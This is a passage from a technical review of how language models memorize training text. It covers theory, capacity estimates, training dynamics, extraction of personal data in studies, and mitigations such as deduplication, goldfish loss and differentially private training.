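| Loss or Min-K% | Token probabilities; matched non-members | Weak evidence of training on the text, which may simply be easy to predict | The text may still have been in the training data |
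| Reference models | Token probabilities; one or more similar models that did not see the text; matched non-members | Some evidence for one document, and much stronger evidence for a collection | One exposure often leaves too little trace to detect |
| Membership decoding | The true prefix; probabilities of the top tokens; a smaller model with the same vocabulary; the original text to check against | The passage can be recovered with help, though a short one may be predictable | Another prompt or decoding method may recover it |
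| Extraction | Text output; the original text or a searchable corpus | For a long, unpredictable match, the model has memorized the wording | The model may have memorized the text but not produce it when asked |

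## Why next-token training stores particular passages

To predict new text well, a model has to learn patterns that many documents share, such as grammar and common facts. Next-token training also makes the model store individual passages word for word. One reason is that raising the probability of a training token lowers the loss, whether the model does this by learning a general pattern or by storing the passage. Another reason is that storing individual examples can improve a model's predictions on new data.

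### The long-tail argument

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that accurate learning sometimes requires storing single examples. The argument is about classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, such as "bird" to a photograph. It rests on four premises:

1. Each label covers many subpopulations, such as different species of bird seen from different angles. A few are common, and a long tail of others are rare.
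2. For some rare subpopulations, the rest of the data contains no pattern that gives away the label, so a classifier can't label them reliably until it has trained on an example.
3. Training on one example improves accuracy on the whole subpopulation.
4. The learning algorithm has no advance information about how common each subpopulation is.

Suppose a training set of *n* photographs contains exactly one of an unusual kind. If that kind makes up about 1 in *n* of all photographs, more of them will probably turn up later, and storing the label will help classify them. If the kind is far rarer, storing the label is almost useless. A single example looks the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't store the useful labels without also storing the useless ones.

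Feldman calculated how many more errors a model makes if it fails to learn one-of-a-kind examples. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, with the *i*-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation. Failing to learn one of them adds, on average, one error in about 106,000 predictions. With ten equally common labels, learning none of these examples adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error rate of about 15%.

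### From labels to whole passages

This argument concerns storing the label "bird", not the photograph, so it doesn't yet explain why a language model would reproduce 50 tokens in a row. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extends it to a simplified version of next-token prediction. In this task, each subpopulation has its own random string of bits. A training example gives the name of the subpopulation and the beginning of its string, with some bits flipped at random, and the algorithm must predict the next bit of the string.

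A test example can stop at any point in the string, so the algorithm may need any of the string's bits. If it has trained on only one example from a subpopulation, that example is its only source for those bits, and it can't tell which ones are wrong. Brown and colleagues proved that any algorithm with near-optimal accuracy must encode nearly all the information in a large share of these single examples, including the errors. A private phone number is a similar case in real text.

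The proof assumes that subpopulations are independent, but real documents share words, grammar and subject matter. Brown and colleagues expect a weaker result to hold without that assumption. The proof also covers only near-optimal algorithms, and a language model of limited size may be far from optimal on rare text. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) questions how well such theorems apply to typical datasets.

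Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, tested the idea on 18 open models. They trained the models on strings from artificial languages whose grammars they knew exactly. A string counted as memorized once its loss fell below the lowest loss a model could reach without training on it. When the models predicted new strings best, they had already memorized nearly all the training strings in one language and a sizable share in another, so stopping training at that point did not prevent memorization. However, a string counted as memorized even if its loss was only slightly below the threshold, so many of these strings may have been impossible to extract.

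Some memorization seems avoidable. When Ghosh and colleagues temporarily skipped the strings with the lowest loss, memorization fell and the average loss on new strings was similar or lower. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) increased memorization by blending the usual loss with a version that sharpens the model's probabilities. Giving the sharpened version more weight raised accuracy on training examples but left accuracy on unseen examples stable, so the additional memorization did not help the model on new examples.

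The long-tail argument is strongest for text that will occur again. A software licence will appear on thousands of new web pages, so storing it makes a model better at predicting new text. The argument gives much less reason to store a paragraph that nobody will repeat, except that training can't identify such paragraphs in advance.

### How much a model can store

A model's storage space is also limited. Morris and colleagues measured the limit by training small GPT-style models on random tokens. Random data has no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its loss only by memorizing. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which gives 704 bits for a 64-token sequence. As the researchers added training sequences, the total memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with one million parameters can store about 5,000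 of the sequences.

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the same rate applies, its capacity is

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 = 2.88 \times 10^{10} \text{ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes}$$

and its capacity per training token is

$$\frac{2.88 \times 10^{10}}{1.5 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.002 \text{ bits}$$

Suppose that general knowledge of language gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 on average. Storing a passage exactly then takes 3 more bits per token. If the model used its entire capacity this way, it could store 9.6 billion tokens, or 0.06% of the training text, and would have no room left for grammar or facts.

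The estimate of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most about 20 million parameters, so applying it here means extrapolating by a factor of 400. It is also a lower bound, because a better training procedure might store more. But the conclusion would hold even at 16 bits, the most that a weight saved as a 16-bit number can hold, because that would be enough for only 0.3% of the text.

But a single book takes up very little space. At 3 bits per token, a novel of 100,000 tokens needs 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's estimated capacity. A model can therefore store several famous novels in full even though it can't store most of its training data.

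Limited capacity also favors general patterns. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, loss on new text began to fall only once the dataset was too large for the model to memorize. They suggest that a model that can't store every passage separately has to share information between them. Storing a passage can still be worthwhile if it is repeated often. A 50-token passage stored at 3 bits per token takes up 150 bits. Storing it reduces the total training loss by 150 bits if the passage occurs once, and by 150,000 bits if it occurs 1,000 times.

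### Recited, reconstructed and recollected text

Models also reproduce some passages that seem to be rare in their training data, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Researchers who study Pythia classify memorized passages as reconstructed, recited or recollected. Reconstructed passages follow a predictable pattern. Of the rest, those with more than five exact copies in the training data count as recited, and those with five or fewer as recollected. Recited passages are the most common. The cutoff of five is arbitrary, and the count excludes near-duplicates.

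Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found that Pythia 6.9B correctly completed a list of medical abbreviations and their meanings that occurred only once in its training data. An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training reached that text, could also complete the list, so the correct completion does not show that the model memorized it from a single exposure. The same may be true of some other passages classified as recollected.

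### Memorization and forgetting during training

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models memorize a substantial share of their training tokens before they start to overfit, meaning before loss on new text begins to rise. The researchers trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorized if it was the model's top choice given the true text before it. Larger models generally memorized more before overfitting. The models memorized nouns and numbers faster than verbs and adjectives. The researchers suggest that names and numbers help to identify a particular passage.

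To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues paused training, trained the model once on a batch of new text, and then resumed training on the original data. Accuracy on the new batch fell quickly at first, then levelled off. It levelled off higher in larger models, which the researchers interpret as less forgetting. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so general skill probably accounts for part of that difference. Training on the batch several times instead of once raised the same model's final accuracy by only about one percentage point, but this is stronger evidence of lasting memory because the model's size didn't change.

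Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, followed individual passages through the training of Pythia models. They used discoverable extraction, with a prefix and suffix of 32 tokens each, to decide which passages the finished models had memorized. For each model they chose 32 recited passages, 32 recollected passages, and two groups of 32 unmemorized passages, one with many copies and one with few.

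In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited passages had diverged from the loss on the comparison groups by training step 256. The loss on recollected passages diverged after about 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorized passages, almost twice the share in the comparison groups. The model's score on a basic grammar test levelled off around the same time, so memorization and grammar developed together, although many passages became fully extractable only much later.

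To explain why some passages last, the researchers split each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of a training update:

$$\text{change in loss} = -\,\text{sensitivity} \times \text{size of update} \times \text{alignment}$$

Sensitivity is how strongly the passage's loss responds to changes in the weights. Alignment runs from −1 to 1, and is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that makes the passage more probable and negative if that direction makes it less probable.

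Updates from a passage's own text had an average alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the comparison groups. Updates from other training text increasingly worked against recited passages, but had almost no average effect on recollected ones. Weight decay, which routinely shrinks the weights slightly, also weakened memorization of recited passages more than of recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs many copies because other training keeps overwriting it, while recollected text persists because other training mostly doesn't affect it.

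This explanation is plausible, but cause and effect could partly run the other way. If a passage's loss has stopped changing, the updates that strengthen it must balance those that weaken it. A passage that occurs often would then show more erosion simply because it also gets more reinforcement. The team also simulated the updates from saved checkpoints instead of observing the original ones, and each group was small.

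The team also could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorized by the same models. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A test that requires all 32 tokens to match can therefore give different results for the same weights.

### Why better models memorize more easily

The Stanford team tested memorization by inserting passages into Pythia's training data. They continued training two copies of a checkpoint on the same data, except that one copy's data included a chosen passage at regular intervals. This let them vary the passage and the number of repetitions while keeping almost everything else the same.

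Among models of the same size, later checkpoints were better language models and memorized longer stretches of the inserted passages. They also had more difficulty with passages whose tokens the researchers had shuffled. The models memorized passages verbatim only after many repetitions.

Better language models may memorize passages more easily because they need to store less additional information. If a model already gives each correct token a probability of 1/8, storing 50 tokens exactly takes 150 more bits. If a better model uses its knowledge of grammar and common phrases to give each one a probability of 1/2, storing them takes only 50 more bits. Shuffling the tokens removes most of this advantage because the model's knowledge of English no longer helps it predict the next one.

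Predictable text is easier to memorize word for word, but the copyright traps that were easiest to detect were the most surprising ones. These results can both hold because training has more room to raise the probability of a surprising passage, which helps detection. Even after that increase, the probability may still be too low for the model to reproduce the passage.

### Where a network stores a passage

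If a passage had its own small set of weights, a developer could delete the passage without affecting anything else. The Stanford team looked for such a set using the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*, which most models with about 7 billion parameters have memorized. At each layer, a model computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The researchers replaced one hidden state at a time with a state from an unrelated prompt. If the continuation changed, the original state had carried information used to produce it.

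The sentence ends with "thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on a middle-layer state for the name "Dursley", but "much" depended only on "very" and "thank", which the model had just generated. A few tokens in the prompt can therefore trigger a memorized passage, and the model can then produce some of the words from ordinary knowledge of English. The trigger doesn't have to be exact, since the model continued the sentence the same way when the researchers changed the family's name to Weasley, another family in the series, and altered some other words.

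Eichin and colleagues studied weights instead of hidden states. They ranked the weights by how much each had helped to memorize the chosen passages, then set the highest-ranked ones to zero. In Pythia 1B, zeroing at most about 20,000 of roughly a billion weights stopped the model from completing any of the passages, while its loss on the comparison text rose by less than 0.1. They had to leave out the input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the start of the network, because zeroing those made the model worse on memorized and ordinary text alike.

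Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (one of the units in such a layer) was enough. An earlier study of a small GPT-Neo model had traced memorized paragraphs to one head. These findings are steps toward identifying a circuit, a small group of components that produces a particular behavior.

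A component can be necessary for reciting a passage without containing its words. Eichin and colleagues found signs of memorization throughout the network, particularly in the lower layers, so the head may retrieve or pass on information that other weights hold. They also tested only the original 32-token prompts, which can miss memorized text that other prompts recover. The Stanford team applied three methods for removing memorized text to 90 passages, then prompted the models with text from later in each passage or with a few words changed. The models reproduced 10 to 15 more tokens of the original text with these prompts than with the standard ones.

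Another way to look for the boundary between memorized text and general computation is to measure the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in a given direction. A change that disrupts English grammar raises the loss on almost every sentence, so the average loss curves steeply in that direction. If a change disrupts only one stored passage, the loss on that passage may rise greatly, but the average over a million others barely changes. Removing the directions in which the average loss is nearly flat should therefore damage memorized passages before grammar. But a rarely used fact or skill could look just like a memorized passage, so removing one might remove the other.

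### Is left-to-right prediction the cause?

Diffusion language models provide a useful comparison because they don't have to generate text from left to right. During training, the software hides a random selection of tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. The loss is

$$L = -\,\text{average of } \frac{1}{t} \sum_{\text{hidden } i} \log P(w_i \mid \text{visible tokens})$$

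where *t* is the share of tokens hidden, which varies at random. To generate text, the model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over one or more steps.

Memorization doesn't require left-to-right prediction, because diffusion models can memorize too. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes small diffusion models trained on Wikipedia text. At first, their loss fell on both training and new text. Later, the loss on new text rose, and the models began to copy training passages. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), diffusion models trained on little data restored damaged training text perfectly but failed on new text. With enough data, they did equally well on both, though a larger model needed more data to do so.

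It may still increase how much someone can extract. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained an autoregressive model and a diffusion model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data. They trained both for one more pass on Enron emails, then prompted them with the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number. They also tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how many of 3,000 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers each model had at least a 50% chance of producing within 10,000 attempts.

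| Model | Hidden tokens filled in | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 1.1B | One at a time | 213 | 5 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | All at once | 0 | 0 |
| Diffusion, 1.1B | One at a time | 16 | 0 |
| LLaDA, 8B | All at once | 9 | 7 |
| LLaDA, 8B | One at a time | 179 | 23 |

Filling in hidden tokens one at a time helps because the model can use each token to predict the rest. Suppose two hidden tokens are equally likely to be "New York" or "Los Angeles", and the correct answer is "New York". A model that samples both tokens at once is right only a quarter of the time, because it may also produce "New Angeles" or "Los York". If it samples the first token and then uses it to predict the second, "York" is almost certain to follow "New", so the chance of being right rises to about half.

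The comparison of the two 1.1B models is well controlled, but the prompt favors the autoregressive one. The autoregressive model is always trained to predict a continuation from the text before it. The diffusion model is trained on text with tokens hidden at random, so it rarely sees a passage where only the continuation is hidden. Of the about 10²⁹ ways to hide 50 tokens out of 100, only one leaves exactly the first half visible. Luo and colleagues also suggest that random hiding makes long unbroken passages harder to learn.

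In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) gave diffusion models prompts better suited to how these models work. They trained LLaDA for five passes over web text and tested it on 100-token passages with half the tokens hidden. It exactly restored 0.18% of passages when the visible tokens were the first 50, and 0.41% when they were the first 25 and the last 25.

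The difference was much larger for private information. After similar training on Enron emails, LLaDA recovered 16.3% of email addresses from the text before them, compared with 35.9% for Llama 2 7B, an autoregressive model. Given the text on both sides of a hidden address, as in a redacted document, LLaDA recovered 40.5%. Before training on the emails, it had recovered 1.4% under the same conditions, so it could not have guessed most of the addresses from context.

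Wang and Asokan also let Llama 2 use the text after an address. They had it generate 16 candidates, added the following text to each, and kept the most probable result. This raised its score to about 50%, still higher than LLaDA's. LLaDA and Llama 2 differ in architecture and earlier training, so this comparison is weaker than the one between the matched 1.1B models. The two studies suggest that left-to-right training makes memorized text easier to extract from its opening words, and that a test using only those words underestimates how much a diffusion model has stored.

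## Model size, repetition and training method

Models trained on the same objective can differ greatly in how much text they memorize. Much of the difference comes from developers' choices about model size, how often and when a text appears in training, and how the training procedure handles it.

### Size and number of copies

In 2022, Carlini, Lee and colleagues published the relations that later studies usually start from. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on passages from the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public collection on which those models had trained. Their sample gave rare and heavily repeated passages similar weight, and they counted a passage as memorized if greedy decoding reproduced its last 50 tokens. The share of memorized passages rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or about 6 points with each doubling. The share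 also rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies, from 2 copies to about 900. Both relations are log-linear, meaning that the share forms a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size or number of copies.

The GPT-2 models had not trained on the Pile, and the larger ones did hardly better than the smaller ones on the same passages. General skill at prediction therefore doesn't explain the trend.

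The 19-point figure applies only to this sample, which contained much more repeated text than the Pile does. On randomly chosen passages with 950 tokens of prompt, the rate was 4% for the smallest model, 7% for the largest and 2% for the control, GPT-2 XL.

Later studies mostly confirmed that larger models memorize more than smaller ones of the same family. *Shared Path* (2025) reports that a multilingual model with 13 billion parameters completed 1.56% of training passages exactly, compared with 0.32% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model in the same family. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which Llama models with 1 billion parameters memorized less text verbatim than 3-billion-parameter models trained under the same conditions. Larger models are also more likely to reproduce passages that smaller models have memorized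 too. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that, for passages researchers could extract from all three sizes of Llama 2, the larger models assigned much higher probabilities.

The exact shape of the relation is less certain. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned five Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same data. A power law fitted their results better than a log-linear one:

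$$\text{memorization rate} \propto N^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent *b* was 0.43 for computer code, 0.39 for chatbot conversations and 0.83 for web pages, so a tenfold larger model memorized about 2.7, 2.5 and 6.8 times as much. With only five sizes, these estimates are rough. For code, the 95% confidence interval allows any multiple from about 1.4 to 5.2. The studies also differ in training stage and in the sample of text, so this result doesn't show that the 2022 fit was wrong for its own models. Neither formula can hold indefinitely, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

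Model size is a poor guide to memorization across different model families. Carlini, Lee and colleagues found that OPT 66B memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data and used only part of the Pile, and Carlini's team couldn't tell which mattered more. The T5 models, which learn to fill in deleted tokens, memorized about a tenth as much as comparable left-to-right models, though the researchers also had to test T5 differently.

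### Why larger models need fewer copies

Larger models need fewer repetitions to store a given passage. They have more parameters and so more storage, but that alone doesn't explain the difference. One reason is that they predict language better, which leaves less to memorize. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) removed this advantage by training small models on random strings of 100 bits, which contain no patterns to learn. The larger of these models still needed fewer repetitions.

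The models also got better at memorizing as they trained. Halfway through training, the researchers replaced all 100,000 strings with new ones. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some new strings after a single exposure. The researchers call this meta-memorization, meaning that a model develops general mechanisms for storing strings as it memorizes many of them. Larger models kept improving in this way for longer.

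The test counted a string as memorized once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly, so the model could still get ten bits wrong. It is also unclear how much of the effect applies to ordinary text, where a model practices memorizing while it learns the language.

### Inserting text on purpose

Most evidence about repetition comes from counting copies that happen to be in the data, but frequently repeated text is also unusual in other ways. Among the passages that Carlini, Lee and colleagues tested on T5, those with 138 to 158 copies were easier to complete than those with 159 to 196. The group with fewer copies consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

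To isolate the effect of repetition, researchers have to assign at random how often the model sees each text, if at all. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. They collected book passages, biographies, chats and exam questions, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data, with fewer levels for the smaller collections. The texts with zero copies served as controls. Before inserting the texts, the team deleted training documents that already matched them. They trained models of each size with and without the inserted texts, on both 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

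The table shows how well loss separates inserted texts from controls, measured by AUC, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Biographies filled in from a template |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Because the assignment was random, repetition caused these differences, not the kind of text that people tend to repeat. The differences are in the probabilities a model assigns to the text, which show signs of memorization before the model can recite it. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, memorization was detectable from the loss at 4 copies, but exact reproduction rose above the control level only at 16. Models with 8 billion parameters memorized more than those with 1 billion at the same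 number of copies.

On almost every task, the model with the larger training set needed more copies of a text to reach the same level of memorization. Sixteen copies amount to one every 6 billion tokens in a training set of 100 billion, but one every 31 billion in a set of 500 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that the risk depends on a text's frequency relative to the whole corpus. Their results support only the weaker claim that a fixed number of copies matters less in a larger corpus, because they didn't test whether 80 copies in 500 billion tokens have the same effect as 16 in 100 billion. Dilution also helps only if the added data doesn't contain more copies of the text, and a larger web crawl often would contain more copies of a famous novel.

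Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books into the training data in equal numbers. The smaller models memorized both about equally well, and the larger models memorized the popular ones only slightly better. Models therefore seem to memorize famous books mainly because the training data usually contains more copies and quotations of them.

### Early and late exposure

The team also trained six models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in when the inserted texts appeared. When all the texts appeared in the first quarter of training, the finished model showed no memorization of them. Copies saved during training showed that it had memorized some of the texts and then lost them. When all the texts appeared in the last quarter, the finished model memorized more than a model trained with the texts spread throughout.

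Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive data early in training. This takes little effort, but the developer has to know which data is sensitive, and could then often leave it out. A text that keeps recurring in later data would also stay memorized. The early memorization that Eichin and colleagues observed in Pythia 1B is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result if the tracked passages either recurred or met little interference from later text. Wei and colleagues ran each timing condition only once, with a basic set of tests, so their finding that nothing remained from the first quarter is less secure than the difference between early and late placement.

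### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates can also lead a model to reproduce text. In their removal experiment, Liu's team deleted the exact copies of certain sequences from the training data and trained a new model. The remaining near-duplicates were enough for it to complete many of those sequences.

Borkar and colleagues found a related pattern in fine-tuning data. They compared memorized passages with unmemorized ones that were equally easy for the model to learn, and counted how often each passage's eight-token sequences occurred elsewhere in the data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median total was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others. Memorized passages also had more overlap in most other groups. Enron emails were an exception for one model because many share headers and disclaimers, but the usual pattern returned when they counted 32-token sequences. The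 comparison is observational, and the count doesn't distinguish stock phrases from near-copies of the whole passage.

Training on paraphrases can strengthen a model's memory of the facts in a text without teaching it any one version of the wording. Wei and colleagues trained models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of identical copies. Given only a person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases supplied personal details more accurately than the one trained on identical copies, at least when the number of versions was high. The benefit was not general, because a model trained on paraphrased exam questions failed to answer the originals.

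### Predicting what fine-tuning will store

If repetition and learnability matter so much, a developer might be able to spot risky passages before training. Borkar and colleagues tried this for fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned a model once on a million sequences and recorded which ones it memorized, leaving out any that the original model could already complete. For each sequence, they also calculated six properties using the original model:

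- how far the zlib compression program could shrink it;
- the original model's perplexity on it, and how unevenly the loss was spread over its tokens;
- the size of the gradient, which measures how strongly the sequence would push the weights;
- how far the loss on the sequence fell after one training step on that sequence alone, both in absolute terms and as a share of the starting loss.

A classifier trained on combinations of these properties predicted memorization in Pythia 1.4B with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.999 on six kinds of text. The properties based on the model were much better predictors than compressibility. The classifier also transferred to other models and kinds of text, though less accurately. It transfers between model sizes partly because they memorize many of the same passages. Qwen 2.5 14B memorized 93–95% of the passages that the 0.5B version did, along with many others.

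The practical test was to remove the passages the classifier rated riskiest and fine-tune Qwen 2.5 1.5B on the rest. The table gives the share of sequences memorized.

| Fine-tuning data | Nothing removed | Random 10% removed | Riskiest 1% removed | Riskiest 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 1.87% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
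| General web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0 | 0 |
| Books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0 |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 2.90% |

The random removals show that training on less data didn't cause the drop. Removing the riskiest tenth raised perplexity on new text of the same kind by at most 1.6% and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. The method works least well on chatbot conversations, which had the highest memorization rate. The riskiest 1% contained only 9% of the memorized conversations in a separate sample. Most of these figures come from single runs, and all use an exact 50-token match.

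How much a model memorizes also depends on which weights are fine-tuned. Xiong and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which updating only a model's final layer led to the most memorization, and training small added modules, called adapters, led to less.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication removes repeated text, one cause of memorization, before training starts. Developers usually combine two methods. One uses an index such as a suffix array to find long strings that occur more than once, and deletes the extra copies. The other compares whole documents and deletes those that are too similar to another.

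Jaccard similarity, a common measure of how alike two documents are, is the number of different short token sequences they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 50-token passages that differ by one token in the middle each contain 46 overlapping five-token sequences, five of which include the changed token. The passages share 41 sequences out of 51, so their similarity is 0.80. If they also differ by a second token, well away from the first, they share 36 out of 56 and the similarity falls to 0.64. A filter with a cutoff of 0.8, which Borkar and colleagues used, would catch the first pair and miss the second, even though a reader might barely notice the difference.

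Carlini, Lee and colleagues measured the effect of deduplication on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original data, deleting repeated 50-token strings cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the filter missed so many slightly different versions. The benefit was larger when models generated text without a training prefix. Xiong and colleagues report that models trained on the original data produced memorized tokens about ten times as often as models trained on deduplicated data.

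The main drawbacks of deduplication are the computing time it takes and the loss of repetition that developers want. Many developers deliberately repeat text they consider high quality. In the training mixture for Google's VaultGemma, for example, a document could appear up to seven times. Deduplication also can't help with a passage that occurs only once but is easy to memorize.

### Leaving tokens out of the loss

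Goldfish loss changes the training objective instead of the data. The model reads the whole text, but training ignores its predictions for some of the tokens. If $G_t$ is 0 for the ignored predictions and 1 for the rest, the loss is

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_t G_t} \sum_t G_t \log P(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

Training ignores one in *k* predictions on average, where *k* is a setting. Suppose *k* is 4, each word is one token, and the training text contains the line below. Brackets mark the ignored words.

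> She hid the [brass] key beneath the [third] flowerpot from the [gate]

Training never teaches the model to predict "brass" after "She hid the", although it uses "brass" as input when teaching the model to predict "key". To reproduce the line, the model has to predict the bracketed words from its general knowledge of English. If the model gives "brass" a probability of 0.02, "third" 0.05, "gate" 0.2 and each of the other nine words 0.99, it would produce the whole line about once in 5,500 attempts. With ordinary training and a probability of 0.99 for every word, it would do so 89% of the time.

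The ignored words must be the same in every copy, or the model would learn "brass" from a copy in which a different word was ignored. The method therefore chooses them with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns the preceding few tokens into a number, so the same preceding tokens always give the same choice. If a near-duplicate has a different word just before "brass", the method may not ignore "brass" there, and the model could learn it from that copy.

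In *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024), researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the same 100 Wikipedia articles 100 times. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with the usual loss, and none with goldfish loss and *k* set to 4. The model trained with goldfish loss still retained some of the text, since the pieces it reproduced in the right order were about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles.

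The method also works on much larger models. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes further training of models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, in which goldfish loss reduced exact matches to about the level for text outside that training. Memorization in the larger model still rose slightly as training continued. Goldfish loss can't remove what a model memorized in earlier training, and the researchers suggest that this model had already learned the ignored tokens when its developer trained it on Wikipedia with the usual loss.

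Ignoring far fewer tokens may be enough. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports tests of goldfish loss that ignored only 2% of tokens. The tests used public-domain books inserted into the training data up to 128 times and measured copying with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. After 128 exposures, an 8-billion-parameter model trained normally scored above 0.95 for most passages, while models trained with goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models did about as well on benchmarks as models trained normally.

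When training ignores 2% of tokens, though, a 50-token passage is missing only one on average. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99, it will produce the passage in about 6% of attempts and has a 96% chance of producing it at least once in 50. Rouge-L scores for single continuations can therefore be low even when repeated attempts would reproduce the passage. The protection is also weak for formulaic text, where the model can guess the ignored tokens.

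### Keeping memorized text in removable weights

Another idea is to let the model memorize, but in weights that the developer can later delete. Each document would activate the units that all documents share and a small reserved group of units. Since every copy of a document would activate the same reserved group, training could store the document's exact wording there and leave the shared units to learn what documents have in common. The developer would switch off the reserved groups before releasing the model.

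Ordinary training provides no such clean division, though Nguyen and colleagues found a partial one in their one-layer models. After training on the second set of strings, a model had forgotten the first set. The researchers then restored its old feedforward weights, which process each position separately, but kept the new attention weights. The model again predicted the first set better than chance, so the feedforward weights evidently held much of the string-specific memory. A developer couldn't just delete these weights, because a language model also needs them for everything else.

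A design that separates the two during training would have some of the same problems as deduplication. If near-duplicates activate different reserved groups, the shared units are still trained on their common wording many times and may store it. Facts that occur in only one document could also be lost along with its wording. Wei and colleagues suggest that their models could be useful for research on separating knowledge from a model's main weights.

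### Differentially private training

The methods described so far make memorization less likely without guaranteeing anything. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one piece of training data can affect the finished model. Let $D$ be a training set and $D'$ the same set with one sequence blanked out. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

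$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. In words, including the sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. Lower values of both numbers mean stronger protection.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters and the guarantee $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Suppose a random nine-digit number occurs in just one training sequence. If the model were trained without that sequence, someone with one guess would have a one in a billion chance of getting the number right. With the sequence included, the chance is at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times that, plus $\delta$, which is about 7.5 in a billion, however they use the model.

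The procedure that provides this guarantee changes each training step:

1. Calculate the gradient separately for every sequence in the batch.
2. Shrink any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit, so that no sequence can push the weights too far.
3. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the weights with the result.

The noise hides the contribution of any one sequence, but a pattern that thousands of sequences share adds up to a signal well above the noise. Very large batches help, and VaultGemma's contained about 518,000 sequences each. Training processed roughly 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, about four times the 13 trillion tokens in the dataset.

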